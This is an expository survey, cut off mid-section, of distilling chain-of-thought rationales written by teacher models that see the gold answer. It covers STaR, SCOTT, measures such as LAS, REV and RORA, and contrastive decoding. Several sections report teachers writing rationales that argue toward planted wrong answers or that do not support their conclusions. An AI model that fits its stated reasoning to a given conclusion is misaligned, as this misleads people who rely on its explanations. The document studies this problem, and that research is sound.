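# Distilling reasoning from teacher explanations written with the correct answer in view

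## How explanations of known answers become training data

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher). The usual motive is that large models are expensive to run. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates that serving one language model with 175 billion parameters takes at least 350 gigabytes of GPU memory. In classic distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible output. This is often impossible with language models, because companies that sell access to a model tend to keep its probabilities private, and two families of models may split text into different units (tokens), so that their probabilities do not correspond. For these reasons, according to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*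 (2026), most work on distilling reasoning uses plain text instead. Engineers fine-tune the student on text the teacher has written, which means they continue the student's training with that text as the text to predict.

Large models answer hard questions more accurately when a prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps first, called a chain of thought. The same prompt does not help small models, and it lowers accuracy in those below 10 billion parameters, as Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) note in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*. Distillation can address this by training the small model to reproduce steps written by the large one. A rationale is any text that explains or derives an answer, and a chain of thought is a rationale that comes before its answer.

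Many of these pipelines start from a dataset that contains the correct answers, and they show the teacher each answer before asking for an explanation. The student later has to answer new questions without seeing the answers first.

The gold label, or gold answer, is the answer a dataset records as correct, but it may be wrong. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites an item from CommonsenseQA, a five-choice test of everyday knowledge, in which Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France. The options for where he might be include an airport and a train station, and the gold answer is the train station. A teacher instructed to justify that answer will do so whether or not it is right.

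### One question, from dataset to student

StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions that leave the necessary reasoning steps implicit. One asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, and the gold answer is no. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this question to show what an ordinary pipeline does. The teacher, the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, is given a few worked examples, each with a question, the gold answer and a human-written explanation of why that answer is right. The prompt then gives the strawberry question and its answer, "no", and the teacher writes the explanation.

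With greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, the teacher wrote that the back is a part of the body, that "the back is not a fruit", and that someone with back pain would therefore not enjoy picking strawberries.

The pipeline now rearranges the pieces. The student's input is the question alone, and its target is the rationale followed by the answer. Fine-tuning minimises

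L = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | q, t₍<i₎)

where q is the question and the tᵢ are the tokens of rationale and answer in order. Every token has the same weight in this sum, so the remark about fruit counts for as much as the final "no", token for token. Nothing in the training pair records that the teacher knew the answer before it began.

A rationale is consistent if it supports the answer that goes with it. The strawberry rationale is not consistent, because its true premises give no reason for its correct conclusion. A rationale is faithful if the model's answer depends on it. Even a student model trained on excellent text can write unfaithful rationales. It may learn surface patterns that link certain questions to "no", and write a rationale that has no influence on its answer.

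Let q be the question, a the gold answer, and r a rationale. In answer-blind generation, the teacher is given only the question and samples from P(r|q). Answer-shown generation adds the gold answer to the teacher's prompt, so the teacher samples from P(r|q,a). At test time the student is given only q, so it must write its rationale without the gold answer.

If the teacher's probabilities were perfectly consistent, P(r|q,a) would be proportional to P(r|q) · P(a|q,r). This is the distribution of rationales the teacher would write without seeing the answer, reweighted by how likely each one is to lead to a. Sampling rationales without showing the answer, then discarding those that end in a different answer, draws from this distribution. A language model with the answer in its prompt does not do this reweighting. It writes text that tends to follow a question, an answer and a request for reasons,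 and some of that text would be very unlikely under P(r|q).

### Three recipes

The first recipe samples rationales without showing the teacher the correct answer, then applies a correctness filter. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) is an early example. The teacher receives the question and a generic request to reason step by step, with no worked examples, and the pipeline keeps the rationale if the teacher's final answer matches the gold answer. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap* (2026) presents the same filter as part of the general procedure. For the small models released alongside *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, the developers sampled several responses to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones, which went into the 800,000 examples used to fine-tune the students. Hsieh and colleagues also don't show the teacher the answer, but their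 method can work without gold labels because the teacher supplies both the rationale and the label for unlabelled inputs.

The filter checks only the final answer, so some bad reasoning gets through by luck. A random guess is right one time in five on a five-choice question and one time in two on a yes/no question. But when a teacher that hasn't seen the answer solves an open-ended problem correctly, that is real evidence that its reasoning was sound.

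In the second recipe, the teacher sees the gold answer for every item. *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls this rationalization prompting. The prompt contains seven worked examples, each ordered question, answer, explanation, followed by the new question and its gold answer. In the blind version, the examples put the explanation before the answer. Li and colleagues kept every explanation the teacher generated. A correctness filter, which others add, would have been much less informative here than in the blind case, because the teacher can copy the answer it was given.

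The third recipe shows the answer only where blind sampling has failed. It comes from *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, in which one model (GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters) is both teacher and student. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The model attempts every training question blind, with a handful of worked examples in the prompt. Rationales that end in the gold answer go into the training set.
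2. For the questions it got wrong, the model tries again with a hint. In a multiple-choice item the prompt marks the right option as correct. One demonstration asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, marks "grocery cart", and continues with an explanation that arrives there.
3. Hinted rationales pass through the same correctness filter. The pipeline then deletes the hint and stores the example "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".
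4. Fine-tuning starts afresh from the original model on the pooled set, and the improved model begins the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call the rescue step rationalization, a word that fits any case of arguing toward a known answer rather than deriving it. On CommonsenseQA, rescued items made up 8.5 percent of the training questions in the final round, and accuracy was 72.5 percent with the step, compared with 68.8 percent without it. The share of training questions that the model could solve without seeing the answer also grew, from 69.7 to 78.2 percent, so training on the rescued items seems to have helped with others. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the step rescued only 0.5 percent of the questions, and accuracy rose from 10.1 to 10.7 percent. The model was weak by present standards. In stronger models, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since measured a substantial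 loss from rationales written with the answer shown, in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*.

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to separate teacher and student models. Their hybrid method keeps the explanation the teacher wrote without seeing the correct answer if the teacher's answer was right, and uses rationalization prompting if it was wrong.

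### Why pipelines show the answer

Many datasets include correct answers, but few include written explanations. *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier work on fine-tuning with rationales relied mostly on nine public datasets, while the Flan Collection, a pool of language tasks with answers but mostly without reasoning, had 1,836 tasks. Paying people to write the missing explanations is slow and expensive, whereas a teacher model can annotate an existing dataset using one prompt per item.

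Showing the teacher the correct answer also produces more usable examples. Magister and colleagues measured this on GSM8K with Google's PaLM 540B as the teacher. The share of its chains of thought that ended correctly rose from 59.98 percent without the answer in the prompt to 79.37 percent with it, or about 1,300 extra examples on their training set of 6,725 problems. Surprisingly, about a fifth of the chains still ended in a wrong answer when the prompt contained the right one. Magister and colleagues examined a subset of the chains that differed and concluded that most of the benefit came from fixing a missing or wrong step, rather than from putting the right number at the end of the same faulty chain. They do not give the size of the subset, so this is limited evidence.

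The items that a blind pipeline loses are the hard ones, and this follows from the method itself. Zelikman and colleagues show that sampling with a filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Write r̂ and â for the rationale and answer that the model samples. The gradient, which sets the direction of each training update, is then

∇J = Σ E[ 1(â = a) · ∇ log P(â, r̂ | q) ]

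with the sum running over the questions. If the model never answers a question correctly, the indicator 1(â = a) is always zero and the question contributes nothing, however long training goes on.

Sampling more solutions is the natural alternative to giving the teacher a hint, but it has limits. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, found no correct solution in 64 attempts for about 13 percent of the problems tested from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The exam has thirty problems, so this is only a few, and the model might still solve them with more attempts. If a teacher solves a problem once in a hundred tries, there is about an even chance that it will fail all 64 attempts. Hints are more economical in such cases, because without them a pipeline would have to generate a hundred long solutions, on average, to collect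 one correct one. Zhang and colleagues use the term "Teacher Ceiling" for the result, in which the student trains mostly on easy and middling problems and seldom sees the ones it could learn most from. *HEAL* addresses this by giving the teacher hints near the point where an attempt starts to go wrong.

In *STaR*, raising the sampling temperature, which makes the output more varied, more often produced correct answers with incorrect reasoning. Models trained on this output performed worse.

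### From 2022 to the present

Early comparisons gave little reason to worry about these problems. Li and colleagues tested all three recipes on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and OpenbookQA, with GPT-3 as teacher and T5-base (220 million parameters) as student. Every recipe beat fine-tuning on bare answers, by between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points. Under the same training format, the recipes differed by less than two points and none was consistently best, though the hybrid scored highest on two of the three datasets. However, the students answered directly at test time, without first writing a rationale, so the comparison could not show whether the training damaged their written reasoning.

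A couple of months later, Magister and colleagues made showing the teacher the correct answer one of their two main recommendations. They placed the answer after the question and before the example reasoning, then removed the chains that still ended in a wrong answer, which left 5,337 of the 6,725 GSM8K problems. T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter student, scored 8.11 percent on GSM8K when trained on answers alone and 21.99 percent when trained on the chains.

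The CoT Collection applied the practice at a much larger scale. Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex write 1.84 million rationales for 1,060 tasks, guided by six to eight demonstrations for each of 26 task families. They found it "crucial" to place the label before the rationale in those demonstrations. They conjectured that this order reduces the teacher's need to solve the task and lets it focus on the explanation. This plausibly explains the method's appeal, but it also points to a risk, because the student will have to solve the task. Codex still failed to write good rationales for some tasks, including arithmetic, and Kim and colleagues filtered the output afterwards. Students trained on the collection gained 4.34 points (at 3 billion parameters) and 2.60 points (at 11 billion) on a benchmark of unfamiliar reasoning tasks.

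Rationales written with the answer in view are still used, including in safety work. A guard model is a classifier that reads a user's prompt and a chatbot's reply and decides whether either is harmful and whether the chatbot refused. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, wanted a guard model that reasons before it decides, but the existing datasets held human verdicts with no reasoning. They gave GPT-4o the prompt, the reply and the ground-truth labels, and had it write the steps in between, producing about 460,000 steps for 127,000 examples. They also instructed it to keep the reasoning consistent with the conclusion. Because the labels had already fixed the conclusion, GPT-4o could do this only by fitting the reasoning to the labels. A second stage of training uses the student model's own attempts, made without seeing the labels, and teaches it to prefer its correct outputs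 to its incorrect ones.

The same work shows that gold labels can be wrong. When Liu and colleagues rescored their largest model against corrected benchmark labels, its average F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) rose from 84.09 to 90.98. If the training labels contain errors at a similar rate, GPT-4o also wrote arguments for wrong labels.

Newer pipelines often combine these methods. In *MatVerse*, a model for materials science, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) have several teachers solve problems without seeing the answers and keep the solutions that match a reference answer. For some other items with a reliable answer but no worked solution, they show the teacher the answer and ask it to reconstruct the steps leading to it, sometimes with key points as hidden guidance. When a synthetic problem has no trustworthy answer, the teacher solves it ten times, and they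 keep the item if at least six solutions agree.

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning can remove a model's explicit reasoning, includes a simpler case as a baseline. GPT-5-mini receives each question with its correct answer and writes a concise summary of the steps that lead to it. The prompt requires the summary to begin with "Okay, " so that it sounds like the start of someone's reasoning.

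## Whether the explanation supports the answer it was given

A reader can see that the strawberry rationale gives no reason for its answer, but a pipeline may produce hundreds of thousands of rationales, too many to read in full. To find out how often a teacher's rationales support their answers, researchers either rate a sample by hand or train a second model to judge them. Using a second model requires a definition of support that a program can compute.

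### Simulatability

The usual definition relies on prediction. A model called the simulator predicts the answer twice, first from the question alone and then from the question and the rationale together. Simulatability is the accuracy it gains from the rationale:

S = Acc(q, r → a) − Acc(q → a)

The idea comes from interpretability research, where *a* is a model's answer and the rationale should help an observer predict it. When the rationale is training data, *a* is the gold answer. Wang and colleagues used this version to compare teachers, with a fine-tuned T5-large as the simulator.

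On a single item, the score is 1 if the rationale turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference. Zeros are common, and they are hard to interpret because an easy question yields a zero however good the rationale is. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, applied this measure to 250 rationales that GPT-3 had written for gold answers from CommonsenseQA, and about 60 percent scored zero.

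A more serious problem is that a rationale can make the answer easy to predict without giving any reason for it. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this using StrategyQA, which comes with relevant facts written by people. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the facts are that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The test compares these facts with three variants. The first only restates the answer ("The answer is True"), the second gives the facts and then restates the answer, and the third is vacuous, meaning that it only combines the question and answer into a statement.

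The human-written facts raised the simulator's accuracy by 13.8 points, the vacuous rationales by 37.6, and the bare restatements by 40.6. The last figure is probably the ceiling, since adding the facts to the restatements brought no further gain. By this measure, a teacher that always wrote "the answer is no" would score higher than one that gave real reasons. This weakness matters most when the teacher is shown the answer before writing its explanation, because it can easily copy the answer.

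### Adjusting for leaked answers

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction, LAS for short. They train one simulator and randomly hide either the question or the rationale during training, so that it learns to predict the answer from either one or from both. A rationale counts as leaking if the simulator gets the answer right from the rationale alone. Write kᵢ = 1 for a leaking rationale and kᵢ = 0 for any other, and let n₁ and n₀ be the sizes of the two groups. With 1[a|·] equal to 1 when the simulator predicts a correctly and 0 otherwise, the score is

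LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ over kᵢ=0 of ( 1[aᵢ | qᵢ, rᵢ] − 1[aᵢ | qᵢ] )

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ over kᵢ=1 of ( 1[aᵢ | qᵢ, rᵢ] − 1[aᵢ | qᵢ] )

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Each group counts for half, whatever its size. Suppose a teacher writes 100 rationales, of which 80 leak:

| Group | Items | Right from question alone | Right with rationale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 76 | +0.35 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 9 | −0.15 |

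Plain simulatability is (85 − 60)/100 = 0.25, which looks good, but LAS is only ½(0.35 − 0.15) = 0.10, because the rationales that don't reveal the answer misled the simulator more often than they helped it. Similarly, in experiments by Hase and colleagues, the simulator predicted one model's answers from its explanations with 93.7 percent accuracy, yet the model scored −15.8 points on LAS because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator.

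Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault in itself. A good explanation often makes its conclusion obvious. Using their simulator, they estimate that human explanations leak about 85 percent of the time in CoS-E, a set of crowdsourced explanations for CommonsenseQA, and about 97 percent of the time in e-SNLI. The e-SNLI explanations are for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

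Such high leakage rates cause problems for LAS. With 97 percent leakage, half of the score for 1,000 rationales depends on about 30 of them. If every rationale leaks, n₀ is zero and computing LAS₀ means dividing by zero, so the score is undefined. This happened when Jiang and colleagues applied LAS to their restated answers. The correction also doesn't distinguish reasons from restatements within the leaking group. On CommonsenseQA, LAS was 0.506 for bare restatements and 0.365 for careful human explanations.

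### REV and RORA

REV, the measure that Chen and colleagues introduced, changes the baseline. Instead of comparing the rationale with no rationale, it compares it with a vacuous one. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluator, g′, predicts the answer from b, and another, g, predicts it from b together with the real rationale:

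REV = log g(a | r, b) − log g′(a | b)

If g′ gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and g gives it 0.9, REV is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. A score near zero means the rationale adds little or nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means it makes the answer less likely. Because REV compares probabilities, it can detect a small improvement that doesn't change the prediction. For 80 percent of the 250 GPT-3 rationales, the sign of REV agreed with human judgments of whether the rationale supported the answer.

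REV has a weakness, however, because b already contains the answer. If the evaluator can predict the answer from b with near certainty, a good rationale can add almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues found that on StrategyQA the human-written facts scored slightly below zero, while bare restatements scored highest.

RORA, their own measure, goes back to the question as the baseline and tries to make the evaluator ignore leaked answers:

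1. A small, simple model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. Such a model cannot follow an argument, so it relies on giveaway words, and an attribution method (integrated gradients) identifies the words that drive its predictions.
2. A second model masks those words and fills the gaps once for each possible answer. "The answer is True" may now also appear as "The answer is False", with the gold answer unchanged. Most of the other words stay as they were.
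3. The evaluator trains on all the versions together, with a penalty that pushes it toward predictions that work equally well on each. Words that change from version to version lose their value to it.
4. The score is the average of log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q), where the second term comes from a model that sees only the question.

The table gives the results on StrategyQA. The scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only along a row.

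| Measure | Human-written facts | Facts, then restated answer | Vacuous | Restated answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulatability | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA ranks the facts above both the vacuous and the restated rationales, and its score barely changes when a restatement is added after the facts. This is due to its first three steps. When Jiang and colleagues removed them, the bare restatement scored 0.673 and the facts 0.121. The method is still approximate. On CommonsenseQA, a vacuous rationale scored a quarter as high as a human explanation, and RORA's scores for individual model-written rationales had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings. That is much better than REV's 0.05 on the same data, but too weak for judging rationales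 one at a time.

None of these measures checks whether a rationale is true, and a false premise can support an answer as well as a true one. Chen and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both list this as a limitation of their methods.

The measures do agree that rationales support an answer better when their writer knew it. Hase and colleagues trained T5 models to explain in two modes, one that saw only the input and one that also saw an answer. In one design, LAS on CommonsenseQA was 3.8 points without the answer and 10.3 with it. Chen and colleagues got a similar result on ECQA, a more careful set of explanations for the same questions. A model that saw the gold answer scored 0.78 on REV, almost level with human writers at 0.79. A model that chose its own answer and then explained it scored 0.58, and one that reasoned first scored 0.56. Their human raters put the four in the same order.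 The comparison is a little unfair to the last model, because Chen and colleagues made it choose from the listed options after writing its rationale, which weakens the link between rationale and answer. The overall result is still expected, since it is easier to write text that points to an answer if you know the answer. None of these scores measures whether a student could have found the rationale from the question alone.

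### What human readers found

In a pilot study, Wang and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen rationales that GPT-3 had written for StrategyQA. They found that 42 percent gave no information beyond the task input, and 37 percent did not justify the answer. They do not say whether GPT-3 had the gold answer in its prompt, so these figures may not apply to rationales written with the answer in view.

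A later count in the same work avoids this doubt because GPT-NeoX had the gold answer when it wrote the rationales. Three annotators rated each of 100 rationales that it wrote for StrategyQA with greedy decoding. They found that 65 percent added new information but only 48 percent supported the answer. Other decoding methods did better. Agreement between the annotators was only fair, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Some failures are still easy to see. When asked whether the writer Sam Harris worships the god Shiva, with the gold answer "no", the teacher wrote that Harris is a Hindu, that Shiva is a Hindu god, and that Harris therefore does not worship Shiva. The first premise is false, and if it were true it would support the opposite answer.

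*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021), the largest human study from this period, gave GPT-3 the gold answer every time because raters in pilot studies had marked down explanations of labels they disagreed with. GPT-3 also received 8 to 24 worked examples. It explained 250 CommonsenseQA items and 250 natural language inference items, and three crowdworkers rated each explanation.

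All three raters found the explanation acceptable for 46.3 percent of the CommonsenseQA items and 31.5 percent of the inference items. The explanations did well on grammar and factual accuracy but badly on substance. The mean rating for support of the label was 0.5 on CommonsenseQA and −0.1 on inference, and the mean for new information was 0.1 on both. If these yes/no ratings ran from −1 to 1, as the negative mean suggests, raters found support for the label in about 75 percent of judgments on CommonsenseQA and 45 percent on inference.

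Sampled explanations were worse on average than greedy ones, but a pool of several was more likely to include an acceptable one. Only 25.1 percent of sampled explanations for CommonsenseQA received unanimous approval, but when Wiegreffe and colleagues pooled four samples with the greedy output, 79.5 percent of the items had at least one that did. For inference items, the share rose from 31.5 to 51.2 percent. So GPT-3 could often write an acceptable explanation for a given answer, but a pipeline that takes only one per item would frequently miss it.

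However, approval is a lenient standard. In the same study, acceptability had a correlation of only 0.05 with new information, compared with 0.31 with grammar and 0.22 with support for the label. Similarly, in the 902 crowd ratings that Hase and colleagues collected, ratings did not follow LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave the answer away. Raters can therefore approve of a fluent explanation that teaches a student nothing because it only restates its answer.

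### Compared with what people write

People who write explanations for a dataset usually know the gold answer too, and many of their explanations are also uninformative. For *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), one of the researchers sorted all 1,221 explanations in the CoS-E development set by hand. About 88 percent added no background knowledge, and only about half of those gave the answer away. One explanation for why a person would like a large house reads, in full, "This word is most relevant".

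Collecting explanations carefully improves them. When Sun and colleagues compared ECQA with CoS-E on 120 questions, raters found background knowledge in 86 percent of the ECQA explanations and 30 percent of the CoS-E explanations. The ECQA explanations also leaked the answer more often. Given only the explanation and the answer options, people could pick the right answer for 78 percent of the ECQA items and 43 percent of the CoS-E items. This fits the view of Hase and colleagues that leakage and quality often occur together.

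GPT-3 was not unusually bad by these standards. When its prompts contained worked examples written by Wiegreffe and colleagues, raters preferred its explanations to those in CoS-E by 79 percent to 7 percent, with the rest ties. The comparison with ECQA was about even, at 46 to 45 percent, and raters preferred e-SNLI's explanations to GPT-3's by 50 to 41 percent. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Raters clearly preferred both ECQA and e-SNLI when GPT-3's prompts contained crowdsourced explanations instead.

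Later models do much better. Jiang and colleagues had four models write rationales for the question-answer pairs in a StrategyQA test set, and crowdworkers rated all 229 items. A rationale scored −1 if it did not support the answer, and otherwise from 0 to 3 for how much new information it added. The averages were 0.39 for Flan-T5 Large, 1.16 for Llama2-7B, 2.32 for GPT-3.5 and 2.69 for GPT-4. With GPT-4's average, at most about 8 percent of its ratings could have been −1, even if all the others were 3. So the rates of a third to a half from the GPT-3 period do not carry over to current teachers on questions like these, and vacuous text was largely a weakness of the models of that time.

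### Checking the steps

A rationale can satisfy a reader and point to the right answer while its steps are wrong. Detecting this requires knowing the right steps. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses two benchmarks that supply them. Both contain multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. HotpotQA draws its questions from Wikipedia, and a companion dataset, R4C, adds human-written derivations. MuSiQue builds its questions by chaining simpler ones, so the answer to one is part of the next.

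The experiment first gives each model the question alone and records whether its answer is right. The model then gets the correct answer, with or without the supporting evidence, and explains why that answer is correct. Evaluators compare the rationale with the reference reasoning step by step. Recording the model's own answer first helps show whether a bad rationale is due to missing knowledge, because a model that answered correctly is less likely to lack the facts needed to explain the answer.

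The rationales often did not match the reference reasoning, even on questions the model had answered correctly on its own. Typical errors were omitting a key fact, using faulty reasoning and adding irrelevant steps. Supporting evidence made the rationales much more accurate on HotpotQA, so missing knowledge seems to explain much of the failure there. The effect was weaker and less consistent on MuSiQue, where the order of the steps matters more. Models often had the facts on that dataset but still did not combine them correctly.

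A rationale may differ from the reference and still be valid. This could account for some mismatches, but not for defective paths or for missing facts that the answer depends on. A correctness filter is also limited, even in the blind case, because these models often could not reconstruct the reasoning behind answers they had got right.

The findings also qualify Wiegreffe and colleagues' report that GPT-3 explained gold answers competitively even on items it would have got wrong. Their raters judged whether an explanation was acceptable, with no reference steps to compare it against. A model can meet that standard without being able to work out the answer.

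### When the given answer is wrong

In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the teacher is given a wrong answer. Their teacher was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, which reads each question with a reference answer in its prompt. For multiple-choice questions in science and biology, they replaced the correct answer with a random wrong option and counted how often the teacher's written reasoning ended at that option.

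It did so on 59.1 percent of the science items (26 of 44) and 62.5 percent of the biology items (25 of 40). To estimate how often this would happen by chance, Ma and colleagues assume that a teacher with accuracy p on questions with C options spreads its mistakes evenly. It then hits any particular wrong option with probability

(1 − p) / (C − 1)

which they put at 13.3 percent for science and 14.0 percent for biology. These values imply an accuracy of about 60 percent. Without a reference, the model scores only 29.3 percent on the science test and 32.0 percent on the biology test, which would raise the chance rate to roughly 23 percent. The effect is large on either baseline. The samples are small, though, and the true rates could lie anywhere between about 45 and 75 percent.

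As a control, Ma and colleagues ran the teacher they use in their own training method. Its input has no place for an answer, and it chose the planted option 15.9 percent of the time in science and 12.5 percent in biology, close to chance. This confirms that the chance estimate is reasonable for that teacher. It provides little evidence about how the two teachers reason, because a planted answer cannot influence a model that never receives it.

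#### Rationalization or compliance

Ma and colleagues interpret the result as rationalization, because they think a teacher that derived its answers would largely ignore the planted one. But the prompt presents the planted answer as correct, so accepting it can be sensible, especially for a model that gets only three items in ten right without help. A person given a hard question and its official answer would often defer to that answer too.

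The probe cannot distinguish compliance from rationalization, because it scores only the final answer. A teacher complies when its steps lead to option C but its last line switches to the planted A, so that the reasoning is intact but inconsistent with the conclusion. If the steps themselves argue for A, the teacher is rationalizing. Ma and colleagues describe traces that show rationalization. In one, the correct option was C and the planted one was A, and the teacher argued that A was correct and that this ruled out the others. Such examples show that rationalization happens, but not how often.

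A sharper test would score the reasoning steps as well as the final answer, and would separately analyze questions the teacher can answer alone. If the teacher normally reaches C but abandons a sound argument for it when the prompt names A, the reason can't be that it was unable to solve the question. It would also help to vary the wording, for example by attributing the planted answer to a stranger instead of an answer key. Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that wording matters, tracing the harm to students to the instruction to argue toward the answer rather than to the answer's presence in the prompt.

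Ma and colleagues did not run the probe on mathematics, where they expect the problem to be worst because a bare number gives the teacher no steps to follow. Planting a wrong answer is harder there, since it requires plausible wrong numbers and a way to match equivalent forms of an answer. The teacher also might not follow a wrong number as readily. The teacher that Magister and colleagues used sometimes failed to reach the correct answer even when its prompt contained it, which suggests that a model's calculation can lead it to a different number from the one it was given.

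#### Mislabelled data

A labelling error affects a pipeline in the same way as a planted wrong answer, and some datasets contain many labels that people would dispute. When three of the LAS researchers acted as the simulator on 600 items, their answers matched the gold label only 70 percent of the time on natural language inference and 72 percent on CommonsenseQA. Some of the disagreement comes from their own mistakes and some from questions with more than one defensible answer, so not all of it is label error. But a teacher model that is shown the answer receives one label per question, and it writes an equally confident explanation for that label whether or not people agree on it.

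In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 four-option questions have a wrong label. If a teacher shown the answer follows these wrong labels 60 percent of the time, it writes 300 rationales that end on the wrong answer. A teacher not shown the answer, which is right 80 percent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, ends on the wrong label in about 33 cases. The correctness filter removes the rest of its rationales for those 500 questions. Showing the answer therefore lets in about nine times as many bad examples.

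The filter does harm when the teacher is shown the answer. It keeps the 300 rationales that support the wrong label and discards the 200 that don't, some of which presumably reached the true answer. Real labelling errors may be worse than the planted ones, since annotators tend to choose plausible wrong answers, which are easier to argue for than random ones. However, the 60 percent comes from a very small model. A stronger teacher might recognise more of the errors, or it might follow its instructions more reliably.

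The automatic measures do not catch these cases and can even give them high scores. Suppose the simulator, reading the question alone, predicts the true answer, which counts as a mistake because the gold label is wrong. A persuasive rationale then moves the simulator to the wrong label, and the item scores +1, the highest score possible. REV can also reward a rationale for an incorrect answer, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. When they scored the chains of thought of two large models, support had little to do with correctness, and rationales for wrong answers scored about as well as those for right ones. GPT-3 answered 77 percent of the questions correctly and Google's LaMDA 59 percent, but their average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99.

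Human raters offer some protection against wrong labels because they tend to mark down explanations of labels they disagree with, a tendency Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted to remove. A more direct remedy is to check the labels first, as Ma and colleagues did when they needed reasoning for their own biology and tool-use training data. They gave Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, each question with a verified gold answer, asked it for a faithful derivation, and then automatically attached the gold answer to the end. They describe the result as consistent by construction. The last line does always match the label, but the derivation may still not lead to it.

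## Contrastive decoding, which favours words that depend on the answer

Greedy decoding fails on the strawberry question partly because the most probable next word is often one the teacher would write whatever the answer was. A question about back pain makes "back" a likely first word whether the prompt gives the answer as "no", gives it as "yes" or omits it. In SCOTT, Wang and colleagues keep the teacher and its prompt but change how it picks each token. They look for tokens that the gold answer in the prompt makes more probable.

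### Two runs of the same model

At every step GPT-NeoX runs twice. The first run has the usual prompt, with worked examples, the question q and the gold answer a. The second run has the same prompt with a perturbed answer a′ in place of a. In one version of the method a′ is an empty string. In the other it is a wrong answer, which means the opposite answer on a yes/no question and a random wrong option on a multiple-choice one. Both runs also contain the rationale written so far, t₍<i₎. For each candidate token t, the growth term compares the two runs:

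G(t) = log P(t | q, a, t₍<i₎) − log P(t | q, a′, t₍<i₎)

A positive G means that the gold answer makes the token more probable. Because G takes no account of fluency, Wang and colleagues add the ordinary log-probability to it:

score(t) = log P(t | q, a, t₍<i₎) + G(t) = 2 log P(t | q, a, t₍<i₎) − log P(t | q, a′, t₍<i₎)

The token with the highest score is the next word of the rationale in both runs, and the process repeats.

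The table works through one step with invented probabilities for the first word of the strawberry rationale.

| Token | P with gold answer | P with perturbed answer | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "back" | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.12 | −1.03 |
| "manual" | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| a junk token | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.00 |

Greedy decoding picks "back", and the combined score picks "manual". GPT-NeoX's real output changed in a similar way. With the empty string as contrast, it wrote that manual labour can cause back pain, so someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries. With "yes" as contrast, it wrote that the spine supports the body and that a person with back pain could not pick strawberries. Both are much closer to a reason than the remark about fruit, although the first leaves the reader to infer that picking strawberries is manual labour.

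### Junk tokens and the plausibility cutoff

The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large without meaning anything. The junk token in the table, for example, also scores higher than "back", and it would score higher than "manual" if its perturbed probability were 0.00007 instead of 0.0001.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which SCOTT adapts, runs a large "expert" model such as OPT-13B and a small "amateur" such as OPT-125M on nearly the same prompt, and searches for text that maximises log P(expert) − log P(amateur). Small models repeat themselves and lose coherence more often than large ones, so the subtraction removes those faults from the large model's output. It can also favour nonsensical tokens. In one example, "1961" was a sensible next token, but "NetMessage" had the highest contrast, 10.6, because the expert gave it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and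 the amateur only 8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Their remedy is a plausibility cutoff. A token is a candidate only if

P(t) ≥ α · max P(w)

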